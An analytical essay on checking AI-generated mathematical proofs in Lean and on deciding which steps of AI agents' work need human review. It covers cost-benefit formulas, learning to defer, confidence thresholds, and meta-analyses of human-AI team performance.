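A proof checker can establish that a proof is valid for the statement in the code, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that looks right but lets the numbers be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, his version is false, yet Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

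That slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a programmer defines a rare type of mathematical object and accidentally sets conditions that nothing can meet. Any claim about every object of this type would then be true, because no such objects exist. Lean would accept a proof of the claim, but the theorem would be worthless.

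The amount people must read to rule this out varies widely. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, relies on over 10,000 further lines. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The crucial definitions are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

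He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that its system proved it. This makes sense for a theorem that claims to give a complete list. If the code misdefined one of the groups, the real group would usually be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But this reasoning doesn't rule out a definition that nothing satisfies.

Sometimes a paper's Lean code doesn't contain its main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers in October, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, roughly one in eight, the code neither proves nor states the paper's main result. One of those papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader could easily assume that the Lean code accompanying a paper covered everything in it.

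The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had a milder form of this problem. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed relying on AI models, without any mechanical comparison, to match the formal proof to the published text. It also objects that OpenAI's Lean proof of its own refutation covers a weaker theorem than the company announced. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the Lean statement and found that it is correct and gives a weaker bound on running time that is still below exponential. That is enough to refute the hypothesis, so only the stronger bound depends on the written argument.

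Szeider also worked out that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility for any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No proof checker would have reported this. The theorem removes the basis for many results about which problems are hard, but nobody will solve a practical problem faster with this algorithm, because no computer could store an input large enough to benefit.

Bad definitions can also spread, because mathematicians build new proofs on old ones. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. People spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing. Anthropic generated 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, but expert scrutiny of definitions has not sped up to match.

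### From finding proofs to digesting them

Tao thinks mathematicians should move much of their effort away from finding proofs. In Tao (2026), *Mathematics in the age of AI*, he describes what the goal of solving as many problems as possible leaves out. Many solutions are wrong, so somebody must verify them. A verified proof may be incomprehensible, so somebody must also write a clear account. That account adds little until other mathematicians absorb it and use it in their own work. Eventually the most important results enter the textbooks, restated in their natural generality and with the right proof, which is often different from the first one. Tao calls this last stage canonicalization and considers it the most valuable.

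AI speeds up the early stages of mathematical work far more than the later ones, so proofs accumulate faster than anyone can absorb them. Journals, prizes and hiring committees still reward people for being first, because they date from a time when proofs were scarce. Tao wants them to give more credit for explaining, refereeing and organising results. He argues that many applications become possible only after mathematicians have fully digested a theory. AI developers benefit too, since they train their models on theories that mathematicians have already organised.

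In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for years. In messages published in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, she said the paper was impossible to read without AI help and its citations were often irrelevant. To get a reasonable statement of what one component achieved, she asked an AI model, which assembled it from claims scattered through the paper.

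Better AI writing would not fully solve this. Tao argues that a proof can be too polished. When people write proofs, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma tends to reveal the hard parts, so readers learn where to slow down. A proof in which every step looks equally easy is hard to learn from, even if it is pleasant to read.

The weak point in Tao's case is the suggestion that AI will do much less of the later work. Within ten days of the Riemann announcement, people were using AI for most of that work. McBurnett lists a rewritten Lean proof about 58 times shorter than the original, an interactive map of the argument and several attempts at a readable account. Rubinstein directed Claude, Codex and Gemini in writing a 265-page guide, but its central inequality still depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced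 a 73-page account with Claude, which also accepts some steps without proof. At the end of November there was still no complete proof that a person could read, but AI had contributed to the drafting as well as the discovery.

If the goal of digestion is for mathematicians to understand why a theorem is true, an AI system can write the explanation, but the mathematicians still have to understand it. Aaronson expects them to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. Like Braverman's argument from values, this reason for human involvement would still hold even if AI became better than people at explaining proofs.

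### Whether a proof that nobody understands is still a proof

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further than Tao, arguing in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that understanding is part of what allows a proof to justify belief. A proof is special because, in principle, a mathematician can go through it alone and become certain without trusting anyone. To do this, the mathematician needs the proof to contain ideas that people can grasp and pass on, but a formal proof can be valid without them.

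They concede that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians often rely on colleagues in other specialities, so their objection is about what a reader could do in principle. The objection has some merit for the Riemann proof. Days after the community certified it, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett).

The best reply is that establishing a theorem is separate from explaining it, and a formal proof is better at establishing it. Anyone who doubts the Riemann proof can download it and run a checker or write a new one. They have to trust the hardware, the checker and the formal statement, but different people can test each of these separately. Checking a proof may require an expensive machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and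 he needed one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Still, renting a large computer is easier than spending years learning the background to a long human proof. Hales, writing before De Toffoli and Duede, made this kind of reliability central to what he values in mathematics.

A conventional written argument does not guarantee a correct proof either, as a rival claim from the same time shows. Alessandro Masullo had produced a 940-page argument for the Riemann hypothesis without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole claim rested on one step that was equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so the argument gave no good reason to believe its conclusion.

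De Toffoli and Duede are right that something important is missing, but "empty" is too strong. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, and Axiom has extended the method to a broader family of cases, conditional on three published theorems. Tao calls a proof that no human can properly explain "incomplete", even when a checker has verified it. That seems the better description, because it identifies what remains to be done without casting doubt on the theorem.

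### Keeping authors answerable

Tao proposes that a result should be published only if its authors can give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it that properly credits earlier work. He also supports the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. It recommends that mathematicians disclose the tools they use and that credit and responsibility stay with people.

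STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules with a similar aim. Submissions for the 2027 conference are public and name their authors, and each must include a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

These rules set out what authors must be able to do but let them find results however they like. This is sensible because a ban on AI would be hard to enforce and would exclude good work like the spanning-tree algorithm. Making names public also gives people a reason not to submit papers they can't defend. The video is a weaker test than Tao's talk because an author can rehearse an AI-written script, while an expert at a talk can ask about a step the script left out.

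### Fields without a proof checker

In medicine, law and business, no program can confirm that a whole argument is sound, because so much depends on facts outside the document. But people in these fields can still agree on exactly what a claim means before anyone argues for it, as mathematicians did. Experts had agreed on the exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof to defend. Similarly, before asking an AI system whether a supplier is reliable, a manufacturer could decide that "reliable" means delivering 95% of orders on time over two years. Otherwise the answer may depend on a convenient definition that nobody notices.

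Reviewers can also look for the claim the argument most depends on, as the volunteers did when they traced 940 pages to one faulty step. But the volunteers could also use Lean to test every other step. A reviewer who checks only the key figure in a business plan may miss errors in the others. The polish Tao described makes such a review harder, because an AI-written plan may show no sign of where its argument is weakest.

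Other fields can easily adopt the requirement to explain the work. A manager can test whether an analyst understands an AI-written report by asking the analyst to defend it from memory. But people can fluently explain a mistaken argument, so the manager still needs another way to check that the report is right. Mathematicians can test understanding with a talk and correctness with a proof checker. In other fields, checking correctness requires separate evidence, such as a trial, an audit or a record of how earlier advice turned out.

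Mathematicians can also safely verify a proof first and understand it later, because a theorem stays true while they study it. An AI-generated treatment rule that a hospital adopts on the strength of past results may stop working, because the hospital's patients and equipment will change. Unless someone knows why the rule worked, the staff won't know which changes should make them stop using it.

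## Deciding which steps need human review

Having an expert check everything an AI system does would use up much of the time the AI saves and could make the checking worse. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for software designed around AI agents, warns that reviewers do a poorer job when they get approval requests too often or have too little time to consider them. Someone therefore has to choose which steps people will check.

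It makes more sense to check a few steps carefully than to check only the finished product or read a record of everything the agent did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that output review misses many of the errors agents make, and that some of their actions are hard or impossible to reverse. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) showed people a long list of an agent's steps and found that they missed small errors with large effects.

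### Eight questions to ask about each step

Deciding what needs human review starts with a list of the task's steps. An AI agent that pays a manufacturer's suppliers, for example, might read each invoice, match it to an order, update the supplier's bank details if they have changed, and send the money. When cash is short, it might also choose which suppliers to pay first. The same eight questions apply to every step.

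| Question | How the answer affects the decision |
|---|---|
| How costly is an error? | Very costly errors can justify review even if they are rare. |
| Can someone undo it? | If people will notice the error and can reverse it cheaply, an audit afterwards may be enough. |
| Can a machine check it? | Run the machine check first and count only the errors it misses. |
| How often does the AI err? | Frequent errors favour review. If they are very frequent, a person should do the step. |
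| Can people predict its errors? | If so, review only the risky cases. |
| Is the available reviewer good enough to catch them? | If not, find a better reviewer or redesign the step. |
| Is there time? | If not, build in a delay or limit what the AI can do. |
| Does the step choose between values? | A person should make the choice, however accurate the AI is. |

The harm from an error includes the damage it does to later steps. If the agent saves a fraudster's account number as a supplier's, every later payment meant for that supplier goes to the fraudster. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) treats the choice of which steps to review as a scheduling problem, in which a person can review only some stages of a long task. The best schedule minimises the cost of the reviews plus the expected loss from any mismatch between the finished work and what the person wanted.

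Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. Irreversible actions may be rare enough to make this practical. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled almost a million agent actions and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, Claude classified the actions itself, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, where people can undo a lot.

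IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) also gives the example of Dayos, a business automation company that sorted its internal IT requests this way. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review at each step was realistic. Its AI agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample later. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

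This scheme's weak point is that an action can be reversible when its consequences are not. Dayos puts access requests in the automated group because an engineer can always withdraw access. But withdrawing it doesn't recover files that an impostor has already copied, and an audit would find the mistake too late. The case study reports that the company saved $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so it illustrates the method without showing how well it works.

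A reviewer needs more than expertise. Gaube and colleagues say a reviewer also needs the right information, the ability to notice and interpret it, the authority and skill to act, and an intervention that is feasible at that moment. For example, a clerk who sees only a new account number cannot tell whether it belongs to the supplier, but could do the job well if allowed to hold the payment and phone the supplier on a number already on file.

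A shortage of time for review is sometimes easy to fix. The manufacturer could hold all large payments until the next morning with little harm. Where a delay would defeat the purpose, as in high-speed trading, the firm can cap the amount the AI may risk. IMDA also suggests that systems refuse an action by default when no approver is available.

Decisions that depend on values need separate treatment because they may have no correct answer. If the manufacturer has too little cash to pay everyone, it could favour small suppliers who might otherwise go bankrupt or large ones who might otherwise stop deliveries. A manager should make that choice, but can do so by setting a policy once and reviewing only the invoices it doesn't cover.

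### When review pays for itself

For the other steps, it is possible to estimate whether review is worth its cost. The calculation needs six quantities:

- *p* is the AI's error rate.
- *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches.
- *L* is the loss from an error that gets through.
- *c* is the cost of one review.
- *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns.
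- *H* is the harm from wrongly overturning one.

Without review, the average loss per case is *p* × *L*. With review, the organisation pays *c* every time, still suffers the errors the reviewer misses, and suffers some new ones that the reviewer introduces:

average loss with review = c + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × H

Review pays when this is less than *p* × *L*, which simplifies to:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × H

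The left side is the loss that review prevents. The right side is the reviewer's time plus the harm the reviewer does.

Suppose the payment agent proposes payments of $100,000, and the company loses the whole amount (*L*) if the money goes to the wrong account. A reviewer catches half of the wrong payments (*d* = 0.5), and each review costs $50 (*c*). The reviewer also blocks 3% of the correct payments (*f* = 0.03), and each of those mistakes costs $20,000 (*H*) because a supplier halts a delivery.

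| Average per payment | AI wrong 2% of the time | AI wrong 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented | $1,000 | $250 |
| Reviewer's time | $50 | $50 |
| Harm from blocking correct payments | $588 | $597 |
| Net effect of review | gain of $362 | loss of $397 |

The break-even error rate is (c + f × H) ÷ (d × L + f × H), or about 1.3%. Most of the cost comes from the reviewer's mistakes, and little from wages. If the reviewer blocked only 1.5% of correct payments, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.7%. Calling the supplier before blocking a payment might therefore help more than hiring a cheaper reviewer.

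The share of errors the reviewer catches matters just as much, and it tends to fall as the AI improves, because people who rarely find errors look less carefully. If that share dropped from 50% to 10%, the break-even error rate would rise to about 6%. A company that introduced review when its AI was poor should therefore repeat the calculation after each upgrade.

The answers to several of the eight questions change the inputs. Suppose the company notices 90% of wrong payments in time to reverse them for $2,000 each. The average loss from an error falls from $100,000 to $11,800, and review is worth its cost only if the AI is wrong more than 10% of the time. Or suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time, but an automatic comparison with the supplier's records catches 80% of the errors. Only 0.4% of payments are still wrong, and human review is no longer worth its cost.

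### When an error would be catastrophic

If an error would cost $10 million and the other figures stay the same, the break-even error rate falls to about 0.013%, or one case in 7,700. At the 0.5% error rate, where review previously lost money, it now gains more than $24,000 a case.

It is very hard to show that an AI system is good enough to work without review at these stakes. Even if a system makes no errors in 1,000 independent cases, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, more than twenty times the break-even rate. The company would need about 23,000 cases without an error to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.013%. It would also have to assume that future cases will resemble past ones.

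Review may be worthwhile at these stakes but still inadequate. If the reviewer catches half of the errors, the 0.5% error rate still leaves an average loss of $25,000 a case. The company should also look for ways to reduce the worst possible loss, such as splitting a large payment into instalments. The rule treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $10,000, so a company that couldn't survive the larger loss should be more cautious than the rule suggests.

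High stakes don't always favour review, because wrongly overturning the AI can also be catastrophic. Cancelling an emergency operation that the patient needs may do as much harm as approving a wrong one. If both mistakes cost $10 million in the example, the break-even error rate rises to 5.7%, higher than when an error cost $100,000. Requiring human approval for anything serious is a sensible default only where stopping is much safer than going ahead.

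Real organisations will often have only rough guesses for these figures, particularly for *d* and *f*, which few of them measure. Writing the guesses down still shows which one the decision depends on. The rule does not excuse skipping a review that the law requires.

### Passing on the cases a person would handle better

An average error rate can hide a mix of safe and risky cases. Suppose the payment agent is wrong 1% of the time overall, but 8.2% of the time for the tenth of payments that involve new bank details and 0.2% for the rest. Reviewing every payment would lose $144 per payment. Reviewing only the risky tenth would gain about $3,500 per payment reviewed, or $350 averaged over all payments.

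Here a person can write the sorting rule by hand. In harder cases the AI can do the sorting, by handling some cases itself and passing the others to a person. Researchers call this deferral. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces a method called "learning to defer" to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag treated it as a joint problem, in which a system learns both to make predictions and to recognise when to hand a case over. The basic rule is to pass on a case if:

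chance that the person is right > chance that the AI is right

Human review should raise the chance of a correct answer by enough to justify the cost of the expert's time. If that time costs $50 and a correct answer is worth $1,000, the increase must be more than five percentage points.

A case should go to a person when the person is more likely than the AI to get it right, not whenever the AI finds it difficult, so some of the hardest cases may stay with the AI. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right and the person only 50%, the AI should keep the case, although neither is reliable. If the AI has a 90% chance and the person 98%, the person should take it.

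The rule works only if the estimated chances are accurate. An AI is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. If an AI reports 95% confidence on a group of cases but is right on only 75% of them, while an expert would be right on 85%, the AI keeps them all and gets ten more per hundred wrong than the expert would. An AI that underestimates its accuracy sends the expert cases it would have handled better itself.

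Estimates can also become wrong through drift, because the AI's accuracy may fall while its confidence stays high. People's accuracy changes too, and much faster. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who is right 92% of the time in the morning but 82% in the late afternoon, while the AI is always right 85% of the time. A rule that uses the radiologist's daily average of 87% sends every case to the radiologist, although the AI should keep the late-afternoon cases because it is more accurate then.

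The method in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* estimates the expert's current reliability from recent outcomes, and it was consistently more accurate than methods that ignore time. But it needs prompt feedback on whether the expert was right. If a hospital discovers a missed tumour only months later, the system can't use that outcome to detect a radiologist's fatigue the same afternoon.

Deferral has another limitation, which better estimates wouldn't remove. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) points out that handing a case entirely to one side wastes what the other side knows. Its test problem has four possible answers and two clues, one visible only to the AI and the other only to the person. In the simplest version, each clue rules out two answers. Either side alone is right half the time, so no rule for choosing between them can do better. The two clues together, however, always give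 the answer. A doctor who knows the patient's history might therefore help more by answering a question from the AI than by taking over the case.

### Supervision as a limited budget

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, treat human supervision as a cost to keep as low as possible while meeting a standard. An organisation using their framework, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), first sets a target for how often the final result must be right. It then looks for the cheapest combination of AI and human review that meets the target. When people review finished work, the calculation is:

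reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases + share reviewed × accuracy after review

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. One audit asked whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence figure. Under READY, the hospital would accept verdicts above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a clinician. The researchers chose each system's threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its reliability was at least 76%.

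Two systems with almost identical accuracy needed very different amounts of supervision.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a clinician | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which it still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

In a thousand audits, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews than Sonnet 5 and still produce a slightly worse result. The difference comes from how well each system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The reported figures imply that about 84% of the Sonnet 5 verdicts accepted without review were right, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. An organisation that chooses the most accurate system could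 therefore pay for more supervision than it needs.

A threshold is less demanding than the comparison used in learning to defer, because it can work even when the confidence figures are much too high, as long as right answers tend to get higher figures than wrong ones. The systems' figures were too high. When they answered "yes", their average confidence was 89% and their accuracy was 86%, but when they called a case medically ambiguous, their average confidence was 80% and their accuracy was 34%.

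Some systems had confidence figures too coarse to be useful. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a clinician. GLM-5.2 sent 10.9% of cases to review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it missed the target because the lower end of the range for that estimate was 72.5%.

The study's main weakness is that no clinician reviewed any cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right. When they lowered this to 80%, the share of cases sent to review rose from 53% to 76%, averaged across all systems and a range of targets. Reviewers' true accuracy could well be below 90%, because the cases that reach them are likely to be harder than average.

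This assumption also explains why, with a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to review. The method adds five points to the target to allow for chance, so the systems had to reach 90%, the same accuracy assumed for the reviewers. The verdicts accepted without review were always less accurate than that, so a system could reach 90% only by sending practically every case to review. The result is weak evidence of how much supervision the systems would need with better reviewers.

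Knowing where an AI system tends to fail can be as useful as knowing how confident it is. Chatrath and colleagues also tried sending every "indeterminate" verdict to a clinician, regardless of the AI's confidence, and applying the confidence threshold to the rest. They expected this to waste reviewers' time. But it required review in 49% of cases on average, about the same as the 53% for the threshold alone, because the systems were often wrong when they called a case indeterminate.

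READY's framework allows extra limits on severe losses, but its main analysis counts every failure equally, which matters when the stakes vary. A $100,000 payment with a 2% chance of error has an expected loss of $2,000, while a $500 payment with a 20% chance of error has an expected loss of $100. A confidence threshold would still send the $500 payment to review first. An organisation with too few reviewers should instead rank cases by how much loss an hour of review is likely to prevent.

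Directing human effort in this way can save labour, but the savings vary. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) examines how to allocate human checks of AI predictions when analysts use those checks to correct overall estimates. Its method learns which tasks benefit most from another check. It matched the accuracy of spreading checks evenly with up to 22.7% fewer checks in one comparison, but at most 4.5% fewer in another.

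A budget also needs a limit on each reviewer's workload. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum for each level of risk. If the queue exceeds that maximum, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Otherwise reviewers will probably spend less time on each case to clear the queue, and catch a smaller share of errors without anyone having agreed to that.

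### Signs that review is in the wrong place

IMDA treats very short review times and a low rate of overrides as warnings that people may be approving everything automatically. But a low override rate could also mean that the AI is nearly always right, and a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that review is helping. In the payment example, the reviewer overrides 3.9% of payments when the AI's error rate is 2%, and 3.2% when it is 0.5%. Despite the similar override rates, review gains money in the first case and loses it in the second, where 92% of the overrides block a correct payment.

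A better test is to plant known errors among the real cases and count how many reviewers catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. Adding cases known to be correct would also measure how often reviewers overturn good work. If reviewers catch few of the planted errors even with plenty of time, they probably lack the information or skill for that step. If they catch the errors only with plenty of time, their workload is too high.

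Another warning sign is that people are less involved in agents' work on complex tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. This may partly reflect a different style of supervision. As users of its coding agent gained experience, they let it run without step-by-step approval more often, but they also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Stepping in selectively can be a good use of attention if the person notices the problem before the agent does something irreversible.

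It also helps to record where each serious error began and where someone found it. If the payment reviewer keeps finding fraudulent account numbers that the agent saved weeks earlier, the company should move the review to the step where the agent changes bank details, because one check there would protect every later payment to that supplier.

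## Testing whether the team beats the person or the AI alone

An organisation can measure what its reviewers add by giving the same cases to people working alone, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Augmentation is the difference in performance between the team and people alone, while synergy is the difference between the team and whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

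Suppose an insurer wants its claims staff to use an AI system that flags fraud. It collects 300 old claims whose outcomes it already knows, and randomly assigns staff to judge them with or without the AI's advice. If staff do better with the advice, the insurer still won't know whether the AI would do even better alone, as with the doctor's 100 diagnoses. It also has to score the AI's own answers, which takes little extra work because the AI already produces them to advise the staff.

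Researchers often don't test the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 451 experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Only 54 of them measured the AI's performance without a person. The rest can show whether people do better with AI than without it, but not whether the team beats the AI alone.

### What 106 experiments found

Nielsen argues against keeping a human in the loop by citing an earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It included only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers found 106 such experiments in papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 separate results, or "effect sizes".

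The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality. To compare the results, the researchers converted each one to Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. If test scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

| Comparison | Effect sizes | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation: team against people alone | 370 | +0.64 |
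| Synergy: team against the better of the two | 370 | −0.23 |
| Synergy in decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 |
| Synergy in creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 |
| Synergy where people were better alone | 121 | +0.46 |
| Synergy where the AI was better alone | 249 | −0.54 |

On average, AI helped people, but the team did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone. The team beat the worse of the two by 1.14 standard deviations, so it typically finished between them.

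In decision tasks, participants chose from a set of options or gave a number. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a piece of text. The gain of 0.19 in creation tasks was not statistically significant, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was significant. This is decent evidence that teams lose less in creation tasks, but not that they achieve synergy in them.

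Telling people how confident the AI was, or giving them its reasons, made no significant difference on average. It mattered more whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that someone who is better than the AI at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

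### Hotel reviews, birds and satellite images

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*. The experiment used the same design for several tasks, including the fake hotel review task that Nielsen cites and one on identifying birds from photographs.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
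|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Bird species | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The teams did better than people alone in both tasks, but only the bird-watching teams achieved synergy. The hotel task used no working AI, so its figures aren't evidence of what AI can do, though people often cite them that way. The researchers prepared the "AI" answers in advance and made 8 out of every 30 wrong, which is where the 73% comes from.

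They also told participants that the system was 90% accurate. Each group had about 25 people. In both tasks, the improvement over people alone was statistically significant only when participants also saw notes about the kinds of cases the AI usually got wrong. One note warned that the AI was only 20% accurate on that type of case.

A third task, classifying satellite images, doesn't fit the pattern. Working with the AI made no significant difference, even though people alone were right about 90% of the time and the AI alone 73%.

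### Newer results with generative AI

The AI systems in the 2024 review are now old, and many were simple even at the time. Teams that used basic statistical models did much worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.59), while those that used deep learning roughly matched it (−0.02). Average synergy also rose from −0.56 in experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 in those from 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues saw as a possible sign of progress.

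Their newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, shows no sign that the progress continued. It covers only generative AI, and almost none of its studies were in the earlier review. As of 26 October 2026, augmentation was 0.53 and synergy was −0.35. The confidence interval for synergy, −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps the earlier one, −0.39 to −0.07, so the results aren't good evidence that teams have got worse.

The synergy figure comes from 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, and the experiments that measured AI alone may be unusual in other ways. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so most of the experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026. AI agents did nearly all of the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

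Individual experiments can differ sharply from these averages. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people and a language model decided how much stock to order, starting from a conventional planning algorithm's recommendation. Across three scenarios, people working with the model scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of the two working separately. This gain of about 10% was very unlikely to be due to chance.

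### The arithmetic of overlapping errors

Simple arithmetic explains much of this pattern. Suppose a person gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no cases right and an AI gets 85. If the team keeps every answer on which they agree, its score depends on how the person settles the disagreements. The fewer errors the person and the AI share, the more often they disagree.

| Out of 100 cases | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
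|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 77 |
| Only the person right | 12 | 3 |
| Only the AI right | 17 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 12 |
| Disagreements | 29 | 11 |
| Correct choices needed to beat the AI | More than 17 (59%) | More than 8 (73%) |
| Score if every choice is correct | 97 | 88 |

If the errors are independent, the AI is right in 17 of the 29 disagreements, so the person has to choose correctly in more than 17 (59%) to beat the AI. If both are wrong on the same 12 cases, they disagree on only 11, and the person has to choose correctly in more than 8 (73%). Perfect choices would then add only three points to the AI's score.

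A team can easily achieve augmentation without synergy. If the person settled the 29 disagreements by tossing a coin, the team would score about 82.5 on average. That is better than the person alone and worse than the AI alone, even though the person used no judgement about which answer was right.

The same arithmetic suggests another reason why teams do better when people are better than the AI. Suppose people start from their own answer and, when they disagree with the AI, switch to its answer 40% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. With independent errors, a person who scores 80 alone would reach 84.4 with an AI that scores 85, just short of synergy. If the scores were reversed, the person would go from 85 to 86.4 and achieve synergy. The person judges the AI's answers equally well in both cases, but in the first has to gain five points just to match the AI.

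This could also explain the satellite image results. A person with the same habits who scores 90 alone would fall to about 88 when working with an AI that scores 73, because the AI could correct few of the person's answers and could mislead them on many others.

As in chess, synergy gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI scored 98, the person still scored 80, and their errors were independent, the person could correct the AI in only 1.6 cases in a hundred and could replace a correct answer with a wrong one in 19.6. To beat the AI alone, the person would have to choose correctly in more than 92% of disagreements.

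*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that, without further assumptions, no rule for combining two sets of well-calibrated predictions is reliable unless it always follows the same side. The main exception is that a rule can safely defer to a side that is certain. A team therefore needs extra information about which side is likely to be right, such as the notes on the AI's weak spots in the bird task.

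### How much the errors overlap in practice

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the overlap on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The human answer, which was the most common answer from three people, was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

Only the people were right on 12.7% of questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Someone who always chose the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. Both were wrong on the remaining 22.0%, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent. Their errors overlap substantially, but choosing well between their answers could still improve accuracy a lot.

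People also shared fewer errors with each AI model than Sonnet shared with Google's Gemini. This lends some support to the idea that a human checker can add something to an AI checker even if the human is less accurate overall.

The researchers tried many automatic rules for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's. On average, even the best rule did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

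Showing people the AI's suggestions didn't solve the problem either. In one version, people saw up to three answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet alone got wrong, and rose by 7.3 percentage points on questions it got right. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but they were much less useful for correcting Sonnet. This comparison doesn't prove that the suggestions caused the change, but it is a good reason to test the team directly instead of predicting its score from how people and AI do separately.

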